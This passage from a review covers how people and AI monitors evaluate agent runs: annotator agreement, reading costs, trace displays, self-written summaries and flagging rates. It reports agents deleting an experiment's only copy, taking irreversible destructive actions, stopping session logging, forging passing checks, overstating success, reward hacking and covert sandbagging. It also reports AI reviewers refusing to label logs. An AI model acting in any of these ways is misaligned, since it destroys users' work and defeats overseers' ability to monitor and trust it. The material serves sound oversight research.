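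Mistakes also cluster. In software repair, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In terminal tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of this increase may occur because any step is more likely to be wrong on a difficult task, but much of it seems to come from agents building on earlier mistakes.

The mistakes that are easiest to see are often caused by earlier ones. AI models sorted 6,967 mistakes from the software and terminal runs by type. Faulty actions, such as commands that the computer rejected, made up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes. Reasoning and planning errors made up 35% of all mistakes and 46% of first mistakes. A rejected command produces an error message that is easy to notice, but the bad plan behind it may seem sound. Checking the end of the run doesn't help much either, because the final step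 looked correct on its own in about 84% of the failed software and terminal runs.

### Harm in runs that passed

A reviewer who reads only the failed runs to save time would miss some of the worst behaviour. Rahman and colleagues describe a run in which an agent building a project ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The build then worked, and the benchmark scored the task as solved.

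The safety audit found 65 unsafe actions across the collection, mostly overwriting files, deleting data and destroying databases. None was necessary for the task, three-quarters were irreversible, and the agents almost never acknowledged a risk. One agent stopped the program that was recording its session, so a reviewer would not have had a complete log. Other agents faked success, for example by forging a passing check.

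Of the 1,151 solved runs, 3 to 14 (0.3% to 1.2%) included an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which AI model judged them. This low rate may not carry over to computers that people work on, because the tasks came from benchmarks, where agents usually have little of value to destroy.

Of the 65 unsafe actions, 54% occurred at steps that the human annotators had marked as correct. This doesn't necessarily mean the annotators judged badly, because they were looking for steps that led away from a solution, and deleting a directory to free space does not. But reviewers who check only whether an agent is making progress will tend to approve harmful shortcuts.

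### Whether annotators agree

Researchers who build collections like these often have several people label the same runs, and those people usually agree on whether a run succeeded. In Hu and colleagues' study, second annotators judged a sample of runs by three agents and agreed with the first annotators in 97.7%, 89.2% and 98.6% of cases. The paper also reports two of these percentages as the agreement between people and an AI judge, so one of the tables may contain a copying error. Agreement was similarly high in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), where nine graduate students judged 931 runs on mobile devices and pairs of them agreed on 88.4%.

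People often disagree about where a run went wrong. Zhang and colleagues asked 22 computer science students to find the root cause of failed runs, and compared 310 pairs of answers. Only 40.3% of the pairs named the same step. Allowing a difference of up to five steps raised the figure to 50.3%, and in 38.1% of the pairs the two answers were more than 20 steps apart. The students agreed more often (66.1%) on which of the system's roles, such as the planner or the booking agent, was responsible.

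| Question | Runs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Did the run succeed? | Desktop tasks, Hu and colleagues | 89–99% (kappa 0.77–0.88) |
| Did the run succeed? | Mobile tasks, *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* | 88% (kappa about 0.77) |
| Does the run contain a mistake? | Mixed tasks, Rahman and colleagues | kappa 0.77 |
| Which step was the first mistake? | The same runs | kappa 0.73 |
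| Which steps were wrong? | 50 failed runs, Qi and colleagues | kappa 0.54 |
| What became of each wrong step? | The same 50 runs | kappa 0.38 |
| Which step caused the failure? | Customer service, Qi and colleagues | 91% (kappa 0.91) |
| Which step caused the failure? | Coding, Qi and colleagues | 67% (kappa 0.67) |
| Which step was the root cause? | Mixed tasks, Zhang and colleagues | 40% |

(The kappa for mobile tasks follows from the 88.4% and the share of runs that succeeded.)

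Percentages for the two kinds of question are not directly comparable, because two people who guess will agree about half the time on whether a run succeeded, but almost never when picking one step out of 150. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, so it is nearly the same as the percentage for questions about steps. Measured by kappa, the gap is still wide, at roughly 0.8 for success and 0.4 for the root cause in Zhang and colleagues' runs.

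The high figures for locating a cause should be discounted somewhat. Qi and colleagues had three annotators label 110 coding trajectories, then dropped 24 in which all three had chosen different steps. Counting those 24 as complete disagreement lowers the share of annotator pairs that agreed from 67% to about 52%. The annotators also saw suggestions from three AI models and details of the failed tests. Rahman and colleagues' annotators saw AI suggestions too, at least for the science runs, but were told to check every step themselves.

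Two annotators who see the same suggestion may agree more often because it points both to the right evidence or because it leads both to the same mistake. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), an AI model drafted labels for 1,184 failed coding runs before two people checked each one, and the final labels agreed with a kappa of 0.78 to 0.94. Zhang and colleagues gave their annotators only AI-written summaries of what had happened, which did not include a cause. Their 40.3% is probably closer to what people find without being told where to look, although their runs were also much longer.

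### Why success is easier to judge than the cause

A reviewer can check whether an agent booked the right flight by comparing the final booking with the request. Finding where a failed run went wrong is harder, because the reviewer has to identify the wrong steps, work out which ones the agent later repaired, and imagine how the run would have gone without each of the remaining errors.

In a pilot study of 50 failed runs, Qi and colleagues found 381 errors, more than seven per run, counting only steps that all three annotators had independently marked as wrong. One error in each run caused the failure. Agents later repaired 62% of the others, 7% had no effect, and the remaining 104, about two per run, lasted until the end. A reviewer therefore has several plausible causes to consider in a typical run, and the kappa of 0.378 suggests that people often can't agree on which errors still mattered.

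People do well when someone has already chosen the step and the question is narrow. In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), annotators judged whether single actions by computer-use agents fitted the user's task and sorted those that didn't into three categories. They agreed with a kappa of 0.84, though an experienced annotator had first removed uninformative steps such as waiting. In safety reviews, too, people identify what happened more reliably than how it happened. In *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students labelled 50 unsafe runs. They matched the benchmark's audited labels 80% to 88% of the time on the type of harm, but 60% to 72% on how the agent had failed.

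### Human error and real ambiguity

Some disagreements occur because a reviewer missed something. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 web-browsing runs that annotators on an earlier project had marked as successful, and rejected eight. One of these had clearly failed, because the task was to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot and the agent opened one with a mobile phone screenshot. The sample is small and only one expert checked it, but it shows that people make real mistakes even when judging success, on which they mostly agree.

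Reviewers also disagree because more than one step can reasonably be blamed for a failure. Suppose an agent misreads a date at step 10, builds a plan around it at step 20 and buys a ticket at step 30. One reviewer may blame the misreading, and another the purchase, because it was the last chance to check the date. Correcting either step would have prevented the failure. Qi and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both settle such cases by choosing the earliest decisive error, which is a sensible convention, though other choices are also defensible.

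Which step counts as the error depends on the definition used. Wang and colleagues looked for the earliest departure that led to the failure, while previous human annotators of the same runs had marked the step whose correction would have avoided it. Wang and colleagues identified an earlier step than those annotators in 37 of 88 runs. In 43% of the failed runs in Rahman and colleagues' collection, no single step was decisive because the failure built up gradually.

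Annotation forms can also lack a way to record the real cause of an error. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 runs in one widely used collection, a content filter had stopped the lead agent, and the surrounding software had then issued an answer that no agent had written. Annotators could not record this because they had to choose a responsible agent and a step.

Zhang and colleagues' data give a rough idea of how much disagreement is avoidable. Two experts reviewed the conflicting answers against the full record, and the final check removed only 60 of 1,200 runs (5%) for unresolved ambiguity, invalid labels or weak evidence. This suggests that many of the original disagreements arose because one annotator had overlooked evidence. But experts who must choose one answer under fixed rules will usually choose one, so the 5% probably understates the ambiguity. A better test would be to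 show each annotator the other's evidence and count how often either willingly changed their mind.

Even a careful reader may mark the wrong moment. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), one person with a software background marked where 40 runs had gone wrong, and the researchers compared the marks with the agent's chance of success at each step. The annotator avoided flagging successful runs, but most of the marks missed the step where the run was lost, falling where the agent's chances had already dropped or did not change. None of these studies planted errors in long trajectories to measure what share of them people found.

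### What careful reading costs

In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), four annotators with experience in software engineering and debugging labelled the errors in 148 agent runs. Labelling took about 30 minutes for a web research run and about 40 for a coding run. Machine learning researchers then checked the labels in four rounds of about 20 minutes each, which brought the total to about 110 minutes for a web research run and 120 for a coding run.

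If a company's agents completed 1,000 runs a day, reading all of them this carefully would require:

| | Time per run | Hours per day of runs | Eight-hour working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 30–40 minutes | 500–667 | 63–83 |
| With all four checks | 110–120 minutes | 1,833–2,000 | 229–250 |

So the company would need at least 229 people who did nothing else. Few companies would want four rounds of checking, but even a single reading would take more than 60 people full time.

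These times may be too short for a thorough review. Even the shortest coding run contained about 120,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take several hours to read in full. The annotators must have skipped much of the text, though such logs tend to be repetitive. They also did not check facts outside the log, such as whether a web page contained what the agent reported, and Deshpande and colleagues note that doing so would take longer.

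The later checks changed the labels on 5% to 6% of the recorded operations they covered. Deshpande and colleagues take this as a sign of high agreement. However, the checkers were reviewing existing labels, and people are likely to disagree with labels they review less often than if they had labeled from scratch.

Reading a random 5% of the runs would take only 12 or 13 people, even with all four checks, and would be enough to estimate how often the agents fail. But about 95% of any runs in which an agent had deleted something important would go unread, so a company that wants to catch rare harm needs a way to choose which runs people read.

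The annotators in these studies worked in favourable conditions. Most had technical training and written guidelines, and many practised on other runs first. Those who searched for a root cause usually knew that the run had failed, so they didn't have to decide whether anything was wrong. An ordinary user who gets a finished task back from an agent doesn't know whether the run failed, usually has other work to do, and may see only a summary of the run. Such users will probably miss more errors than the annotators did.

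People who review an agent's work on their own projects have one advantage over annotators in that they know the projects. An annotator who sees an agent delete a large directory can't tell from the log whether another copy exists, but the person whose experiment was in it can.

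## Displays and summaries of agent trajectories

Few users read an agent's full trajectory. Most read a trace, the version of the run that the interface shows them, such as a list of steps, a diagram or a closing message. The best evidence on how well people judge a run from its trace comes from three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and runs code. Its interface describes every action, summarises each group of actions and keeps screenshots that users can open from the relevant step.

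### What twelve users missed

In the first study, twelve employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at once, so they kept leaving runs and coming back to them. One task was to calculate how much a family with children aged 5 and 2 would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits. With the right prices, this takes a minute of arithmetic, but ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer.

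The most common fault, which occurred in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the users noticed, but none of them got the right answer. If the guess for one child's ticket is $5 too high, the reported saving is $20 too high, and the final figure does not look odd.

The agent also made choices that the user had not specified. Ticket prices varied by day, and the three users who noticed disagreed on whether to use the average, the highest or the weekend price. The agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, because getting the residents' price meant ticking a box. Only two users noticed, one because Magentic-UI asked and the other because they were watching at the time. At the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page, the agent consistently assumed that the family lived in the state. It seems to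 have taken whichever price was easiest to reach. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues counted such default choices as correct unless the user had said otherwise, so the ten failures don't include them.

The other two tasks went better. One of nine attempts to order a pizza failed, because the user believed a log that listed three items when the cart held only two. Five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes failed, mostly because the agent hadn't scrolled down to the appetisers. Users sometimes noticed a problem but accepted it. One remarked that the agent was not on the official website, which defeated the purpose, but decided to trust it anyway.

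### Flowchart, citations or requirements

For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter displays. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation display gave the answer with a brief account of how the agent had reached it, and users could click underlined phrases to see the supporting screenshots. The specification display had one list of requirements that a correct answer must meet, such as a search for train tickets being set to Friday, and another of assumptions the agent had made, such as a museum member not bringing guests.

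Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether finished runs had produced the right answer. The full trace was always available beside the summary.

| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs judged correctly | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Correct outputs judged correctly | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time on wrong outputs | 427 s | 294 s | 542 s |
| Average time on all outputs | 391 s | 390 s | 525 s |

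The differences in the first row could be chance, since the percentages correspond to only 9, 12 and 15 correct judgments out of 23. Each display was also tested on a different set of three tasks, two with wrong outputs and one with a correct output, so the specification's tasks may have been easier. On some tasks, "insufficient information" also counted as a correct response. People spent the most time with the specification and turned to the original trace eight times while using it, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations, so some of its advantage may come from extra reading.

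Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues base their explanation for the ranking on what people said when they accepted a wrong answer. These people often thought the process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". An outline of the aquarium run would have the same weakness, because finding the ticket prices, finding the pass prices and subtracting one total from the other is a sensible plan even if the agent guessed one of the prices.

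A list of requirements directs a reviewer's attention to particular facts, such as whether the agent found the price for a five-year-old, which the reviewer can check by opening the screenshot. A list of assumptions can include where the family lives, which a list of actions would leave out because the agent never did anything about it. One participant ranked the specification first because it showed what the agent had failed to find, while the other two displays conveyed unjustified confidence.

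This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it separately from the other differences between the displays. Information about the process can also be useful. One person caught an error by seeing that the agent had never checked whether the author of a review had a child, and several people felt lost when the specification separated facts from the order of events.

People's preferences among the displays were less clear than the accuracy results. On average, they liked the specification best, closely followed by the citations, and liked Magentic-UI's original display least. But when eight of them ranked the displays by how well they would support checking, the original came first because of its detail.

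### The combined interface

In the third study, a new interface placed the requirements and assumptions below the full trace and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots. A green tick meant the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant it was unknown whether it had done so, and a red cross meant something contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged four outputs with this interface and four with a copy of the old one. Half the outputs were wrong, and the researchers balanced the tasks across the two interfaces. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes per task.

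Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report percentages and average confidence ratings, and the counts in this table follow from them:

| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time taken to catch an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when catching an error (1–7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
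| Confidence when missing an error | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when rightly accepting | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The hit rate was 54% with both interfaces. The difference in overall accuracy comes entirely from two correct outputs that people rejected with the old interface, and the 95% interval for the effect runs from −0.52 to 0.94 standard deviations. People caught errors about 40 seconds faster with the new interface, but the interval for that effect also includes zero (−1.54 to 0.12).

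The clearest change was that people who missed an error were more confident with the new interface, by 0.85 standard deviations. Even here, the interval (0.01 to 1.88) barely excludes zero, and the calculation treats 22 judgments by at most 12 people as if they were independent. If the change is real, it makes low confidence less useful as a warning of errors. With the old interface, people who accepted an output were 1.4 points more confident when it was correct than when it was wrong, but with the new one they were about equally confident in both cases.

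The researchers suspect the green ticks were responsible. They wrote the annotations by hand to match the agent's account, so the interface showed a tick even when that account wrongly listed a requirement as met. Automatic annotations might repeat the agent's mistakes in the same way, and would probably add their own. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. Many used the web to do the task themselves, which may have hidden a benefit of the new interface. All participants in the three studies worked for a large technology company and had used agents before, and less experienced users may do worse.

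### Finding facts in a log

Studies of other displays report much larger gains in accuracy, but on a different task. In *AgentGUI* (2026), which describes an interface for long agent runs, eight people answered questions about what an agent had done, how it had spent its time and which files it had produced. They got 93% right with AgentGUI and 80% with the agent's existing dashboard (p = 0.031).

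*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a chain of nodes, one for each action. Failed actions are red, and a node's size shows how long the action took. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions, each about an excerpt from a real coding session. The questions covered what the agent was doing, where an error had occurred and what had caused it. People got 95% right with VibeTrace, taking an average of 44 seconds per question, compared with 76% and 100 seconds with the ordinary log.

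*Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) displays an agent's run as a graph and colours each action by its phase, such as locating a bug, changing the code or validating the change. The phase depends on context, so a test run before an edit counts as locating the bug, while one run afterwards counts as validation. The software merges repeated actions into one node. In a collection of 3,973 runs, this reduced logs averaging 35,664 lines to graphs averaging about 35 nodes. Clicking a node opens the original text.

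Five people searched a set of 25 runs for ones with particular properties, first with a command-line viewer and then with the graphs. They found 2 of 25 correct answers with the viewer and 21 of 25 with the graphs. However, the tasks were very well suited to the graphs. One was to find a run with a command repeated at least 20 times, and the graph gathers repeated commands into a single node. Another was to find a thought longer than 700 characters, and the graph shows the length of thoughts by the size of its arrowheads. Practice with the viewer may also have helped people when they used the graphs. Jyu and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

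Together, the three studies are reasonable evidence that a good display helps people find facts in the record. They don't show that it helps people decide whether to accept an agent's work, because no participant had to make that decision. In the aquarium run, estimating a price would not have produced a failed action, so a display that marks failures in red would probably have shown nothing unusual.

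VibeTrace also lets the user start a new branch from an earlier step. In one case, an agent building a meal-suggestion website chose a visual style without asking. The user branched off just before the building began, which preserved their earlier discussion of the site's features, and told the agent to settle the design first. The system then turned this correction into an instruction for later projects.

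In a benchmark test with 20 tasks and five attempts at each, instructions learned this way raised an agent's success rate from 65% to 68%, a gain of three successes in 100 attempts. The benchmark's own tests triggered the corrections, which were stock sentences rather than feedback from people. The result therefore doesn't show how well people steer an agent or whether their steering improves its work.

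### More failures reported, less effort, more confidence

Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *DiLLS* that developers lose track of the overall plan when they read a log line by line. Their system therefore summarises a run at three levels. The top level shows the agent's successive plans and why it replaced them, the middle level shows the operations behind each part of a plan, and the bottom level shows the log itself.

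Twelve developers each diagnosed two failed runs, one with DiLLS and one with a plain log, and had 20 minutes for each. They reported an average of 3.67 failures with DiLLS and 2.25 with the log. The additional failures were mostly bad plans and skipped steps, which are hard to see in individual log entries. But the researchers had no list of the true failures, and even trained annotators often disagree about causes, so some of the reported failures may be false alarms.

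The developers also agreed with each other more when they used DiLLS. With it, 58% of failures were reported by all three people who examined the case, compared with 20% with the log, though the three DiLLS users had all read the same summary. The developers' average confidence rose from 3.42 to 4.50 out of 5, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study gives reason not to treat higher confidence as a sign of accuracy.

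Research agents produce longer runs and more varied results. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an overnight run in which an agent read more than 120 papers, carried out 46 experiments and wrote 166 reports. The agent also reduced six families of models to two and adopted a scoring rule that discarded partly correct answers. Someone reading only the findings would not know that either choice had shaped them. Researchers interviewed for *Atlas* typically spent between half an hour and more than two hours making sense of a run.

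Atlas draws the run as a tree of the directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, and links them to the papers and experiments involved. Fourteen researchers reviewed one run with Atlas and another with an ordinary chat window and files. With Atlas, they reported a better understanding of the agent's decisions and a much lower workload. Both matter to someone facing 166 reports, but self-reported understanding is weak evidence of actual understanding.

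Developers may also want to know why an agent succeeds at a task in one run and fails in another. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a display that lines up repeated runs by the information the agent obtained in each, even if it obtained that information in different ways. In a case study, an agent tried five times to rebalance an investment portfolio. The display showed in which runs it had found, for example, the price of Toyota shares and the exchange rate for the yen. In some runs the agent kept searching the same websites until a CAPTCHA blocked it, while in others it wrote a program to fetch the data and got further.

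The developer in the case study had helped design InconLens. Five others then worked through the same example, praised the system and reported a low workload. They did not try another tool for comparison, and nobody measured whether their diagnoses were right. *Agent ATO* (2026) also uses case studies to present its display, a timeline in which users can highlight repeated commands and open the original output.

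### Labels tied to quotations

Another approach keeps the text and labels what the agent is doing in it. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) offers Act·ONOMY, a vocabulary of 10 kinds of action divided into 46 subtypes and 120 finer categories. A language model attaches each label to the passage that supports it, so a reader can see the evidence immediately.

In one failed run, an agent changed code in the web framework Django. Four labelled passages show it concluding that the change had been applied, saying that a test would be prudent, admitting that it couldn't run a server, and submitting anyway. A reader could easily miss this sequence in a long log, because each sentence sounds responsible. Gao and colleagues then checked 32 runs by the same agent. It made this kind of admission and then submitted in 4 of 16 failed runs and 1 of 16 successful ones, which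 is too few cases to establish a connection with failure.

Two of the researchers agreed well when they labelled 20 test sentences, with a kappa of 0.87 for the main actions and 0.72 for the subtypes. But the sentences were descriptions of agents in research papers, and the agents' own writing is messier. Gao and colleagues say using the labels for diagnosis needs further validation. They did not test whether people who see the labels judge runs better.

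*Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) describes a workbench for reviewers who want to apply their own labels. It converts logs from six formats into a nested list of steps, with editable questions about each step. In the paper's example, several cooperating agents correctly identify the actor Bill McCutcheon as the answer to a quiz question, but they spend eight search cycles on Charlie Chaplin and Marlon Brando along the way. When one agent has to confirm that McCutcheon was an actor, its reasoning gives "software engineer" but its answer is yes. A reviewer who only marked the run as right or wrong would miss both problems.

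Annotrace uses a language model to suggest the questions and answer them before the person does. The software never overwrites a person's answer, and it records who gave each one. A team that wants to measure unaided human judgment should still have people label some steps without suggestions. Huang and colleagues report that two models gave the same answer 91% of the time (kappa 0.82), but the comparison covers only 22 answers.

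### Searching thousands of runs

A good display of one run isn't enough when there are thousands of runs. Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for understanding AI systems, introduces Docent in *Analyzing long agent transcripts*. Docent is a tool for analysing groups of runs, where a single run can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens.

Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes how Docent users can investigate questions such as whether agents try to open files that don't exist. A model first reads each run separately and describes any such attempts. A second step groups the descriptions, for example by cause, and the user can then open the runs in a group. Docent also lets people record their own judgments of particular runs and refine the written criteria that a model applies to the rest.

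Government bodies use similar tools. The UK AI Security Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes the institute's open-source program. In *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports that AI-based tools helped it find and fix cases of cheating in its own tests. Searches like these make large collections manageable, but the person sees only the runs a model has picked out, and often sees the model's description before the run itself.

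### Who writes the summary

When a coding agent finishes a task, the developer usually reads a message that the agent wrote about its own work, whereas older software displays showed information that a designer had chosen. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such messages with logs from 5,851 real coding sessions. The messages referred to about one action in eleven. A model that read only the message could reconstruct about a fifth of the log, measured by the types of action in the log.

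These figures mostly reflect how short the messages are. Sessions averaged about 65 actions and final messages about four claims, and the method matched each claim to at most one action. A message that mentioned every action would be as long as the log. More worrying for reviewers, messages from sessions that later needed human correction were no less complete than the others, so a message's completeness does not help reviewers identify which sessions need correction.

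The researchers also tested whether messages drift towards what the agent had planned to do. They reduced the plan, the log and the message to sequences of action types and calculated:

drift = share of the message that matches the plan − share of the message that matches the log

Each share counts the steps that appear in both sequences in the same order. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run a test, but reads the file and edits it twice. If its message describes reading, editing and testing, all three steps match the plan and two match the log, so the drift is 1 − 0.67, or 0.33. Across all sessions, the messages did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. But drift increased as the agent's actions departed further from its plan, which is when a reader most needs an accurate account.

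Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could not say how often the messages were false, because their method of checking failed. They had used a language model to judge whether the log supported each claim that simple matching rules could not settle. When they checked 99 of these judgments by hand, they found 63 claims unsupported, but the model had accepted 37 of those. The model's hit rate for unsupported claims was 41%, its false alarm rate was 19%, and its agreement with the hand coding was low (kappa = 0.19). The sample was not representative, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents make unsupported claims, but it does show that a second model can accept too many of them. The checking model was a version of Claude, and most of the sessions came from Claude Code, but the study could not determine whether that connection made the model more likely to accept claims.

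An agent's summary also repeats the agent's false beliefs. If the agent has forgotten that the youth price was a guess, it will report the price as a fact. DiLLS has a similar weakness because it asks the agents to evaluate their own progress. One participant noticed that the agents had recorded progress for finding an article they had already found under an earlier plan. She used this to diagnose the fault, but a reader who trusted the record would have been misled. InconLens uses a model to decide whether each run obtained the necessary information. It warns that the model may hallucinate, and therefore keeps the original log one click away.

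Asking the agent follow-up questions helps only somewhat. Suh and colleagues point out that this works when people know what they want to find out, but often they are still working out what deserves attention. The owner of the overnight research run would think to ask whether the agent had discarded partly correct answers only if they already suspected it.

Yan and colleagues interviewed twelve coding-agent users for VibeTrace. These users also doubted agents' summaries and preferred displays based on recorded actions. A program that draws a graph from the log can't include a test that never ran, but it also can't identify which recorded actions matter. Even if the log is accurate, the agent's actions can lead to a wrong answer.

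Requirements are easier to keep independent of the agent's mistakes, because a person can write them from the request before the run begins. Someone still has to check whether the agent met them, preferably against the original web page or file rather than the agent's description of it. Assumptions are harder to list in advance because many arise only during the run. An agent that missed the box for Washington residents can't report that it left the box empty. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, two participants rightly became suspicious when the list of assumptions was very short.

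## AI reviewers that select what people look at

A company whose agents complete 1,000 runs a day would need more than 60 people to read each run once, and a better display can reduce that number only to a limited extent. The usual alternative is to have an AI reviewer read everything and pass a small part of it to people. How well this works depends equally on the AI reviewer's accuracy and on how rare the faults are.

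### From all the runs to a few flagged ones

The AI reviewer receives the agent's task, the record of one run and written criteria for what counts as a fault. It returns a score, such as a probability from 0 to 100 that the agent cheated, and names the steps that look wrong. Software flags every run whose score passes a threshold. A person opens each flagged run at the named steps and decides whether the fault is real. The person also reads a random sample of unflagged runs, ideally mixed in with the flagged ones so that the person doesn't know which are which.

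Some AI reviewers give a verdict on every action, so the software needs a rule for combining the verdicts. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), software flagged a run if the AI reviewer called one action malicious or three actions suspicious. Counting suspicious actions added eight correct flags and one false alarm on one set of runs, but two correct flags and five false alarms on another. A company should therefore test such a rule on its own agents' runs.

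AI reviewers sometimes give no verdict on a run. When Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 as reviewers, both models refused to label the logs. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) measured reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task's measure without achieving the task's purpose. Its detector reached no verdict on many of one model's runs, so that model's true rate could have been anywhere from 25.8% to 54.6%. A company that counts runs without a verdict as sound will underestimate how often reward hacking occurs.

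### How many flags are right

Suppose agents complete 10,000 runs, of which 1% are faulty. The AI reviewer flags 98% of the faulty runs and 5% of the sound ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs | 98 | 2 | 100 |
| Sound runs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 593 | 9,407 | 10,000 |

Only 98 of the 593 flags are right, or about one in six. The general rule is:

correct flags / false alarms = (faulty runs / sound runs) × (hit rate / false alarm rate)

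Here that gives (1/99) × (0.98/0.05), or about 0.2, which is one correct flag for every five false alarms. Changing one number at a time shows which of them matter most:

| Base rate | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Flags per 10,000 runs | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 5% | 593 | 17% |
| 1% | 80% | 5% | 575 | 14% |
| 1% | 98% | 1% | 197 | 50% |
| 1% | 98% | 0.1% | 108 | 91% |
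| 10% | 98% | 5% | 1,430 | 69% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 5% | 509 | 2% |

A lower hit rate hardly changes the share of flags that are correct, but it raises the number of missed runs from 2 to 20. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% triples the share of correct flags.

Base rates of 1% or 2% are realistic for serious faults. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of overstating success in about 2% of them, and severe cases of evading monitoring also in about 2%. At a base rate of 2%, 29% of the flags in the example would be right. Better criteria can help to reduce false alarms. In that study, a language model drafted the criteria from annotated examples, and the researchers rewrote them by hand, particularly to avoid false alarms in severe cases.

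The person who checks the flags also makes mistakes. If the AI reviewer's mistakes were no harder to judge than other runs, a person with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 20% would confirm 78 of the 98 real faults and 99 of the 495 false alarms, so fewer than half of the confirmed faults would be real. People may do worse on hard material. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), machine learning researchers who had an AI-written audit report and about 90 minutes per project caught 51% of the sabotaged projects and wrongly flagged 31% of the others.

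People can also dismiss correct warnings. According to MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026), reviewers at Anthropic sometimes dismissed automated warnings about the company's training environments as false positives and left flawed environments in use. This mistake is easy to make when most warnings are false.

### Estimating what the AI reviewer missed

Checking the flags shows how many are false alarms, but gives no information about misses. In the example, the two missed runs are among the 9,407 that nobody has opened. The company doesn't know that there are only two, because it doesn't know the AI reviewer's true hit rate on the company's runs.

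A person can estimate an upper limit on the number of faulty runs the AI reviewer missed by reading a random sample of the unflagged runs. If they read 300 and find no faults, there could still be about 90 faulty runs among the 9,407, since a sample of 300 would contain none of them about one time in twenty. The AI reviewer's hit rate could therefore be as low as 52%. To rule out more than ten missed runs with the same confidence, the person would have to read about 2,400 runs, four times as many as the AI reviewer flagged, and find no faults.

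Sampling works much better for common faults. If 10% of runs were faulty and the AI reviewer missed half of them, a sample of 60 unflagged runs would almost certainly include at least one. A small sample is therefore useful for discovering that an AI reviewer is failing badly, but not for proving that it misses almost nothing.

Testing with planted faults takes less work. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* checked by hand all 63 runs, from two models, that its detector had flagged for reward hacking, and upheld every flag. It then took runs that the detector had cleared and planted correct answers that the agents had not worked out. The detector flagged 36 of 38 runs when the answers were planted one way, but only 2 of 45 when they were planted another way. The hand check could not have revealed such misses because it covered only flagged runs.

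Neither method helps much with faults that don't show in a single run. In "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks" (November 2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that its monitors mostly missed this. Poor work in one run may just mean that the task was hard, so a reviewer has to compare many runs to see a pattern. In "Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces", Stein, Brown and colleagues note that AI reviewers reading one trace at a time miss failures visible only across several.

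### How accurate AI reviewers were in late 2026

METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, published MALT, a collection of agent runs that people had reviewed and labelled. At a 5% false alarm rate, the best AI reviewers caught 80% to 90% of the runs that contained reward hacking or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). A year later, Hall and Thompson repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At the same false alarm rate, the strongest caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Most of the sandbagging was artificial, because researchers had told a model to underperform and then edited the instruction out of its reasoning.

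Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every fault, because there would be too many false alarms. They consider the models extremely useful for estimating how common a fault is. That seems right for common faults, but for rare ones a small error in the assumed false alarm rate can change the estimate a lot. In the example with 10,000 runs, the company could subtract the expected false alarms from the 593 flags and correctly estimate a base rate of 1%. If the false alarm rate were really 5.5%, there would be about 643 flags, and the same calculation would give 1.5%. People still have to check some of the flags to measure the false alarm rate.

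*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) compared six inexpensive models on 5,021 transcripts from six sources. The best had an AUC of 0.962, and false alarm rates ranged from 2.2% to 35.3%. The two most accurate models were nearly tied, at 93.4% and 93.1%, but their false alarm rates were 2.2% and 3.5%. In 10,000 runs with 1% faulty, the first would raise 218 false alarms and the second 347.

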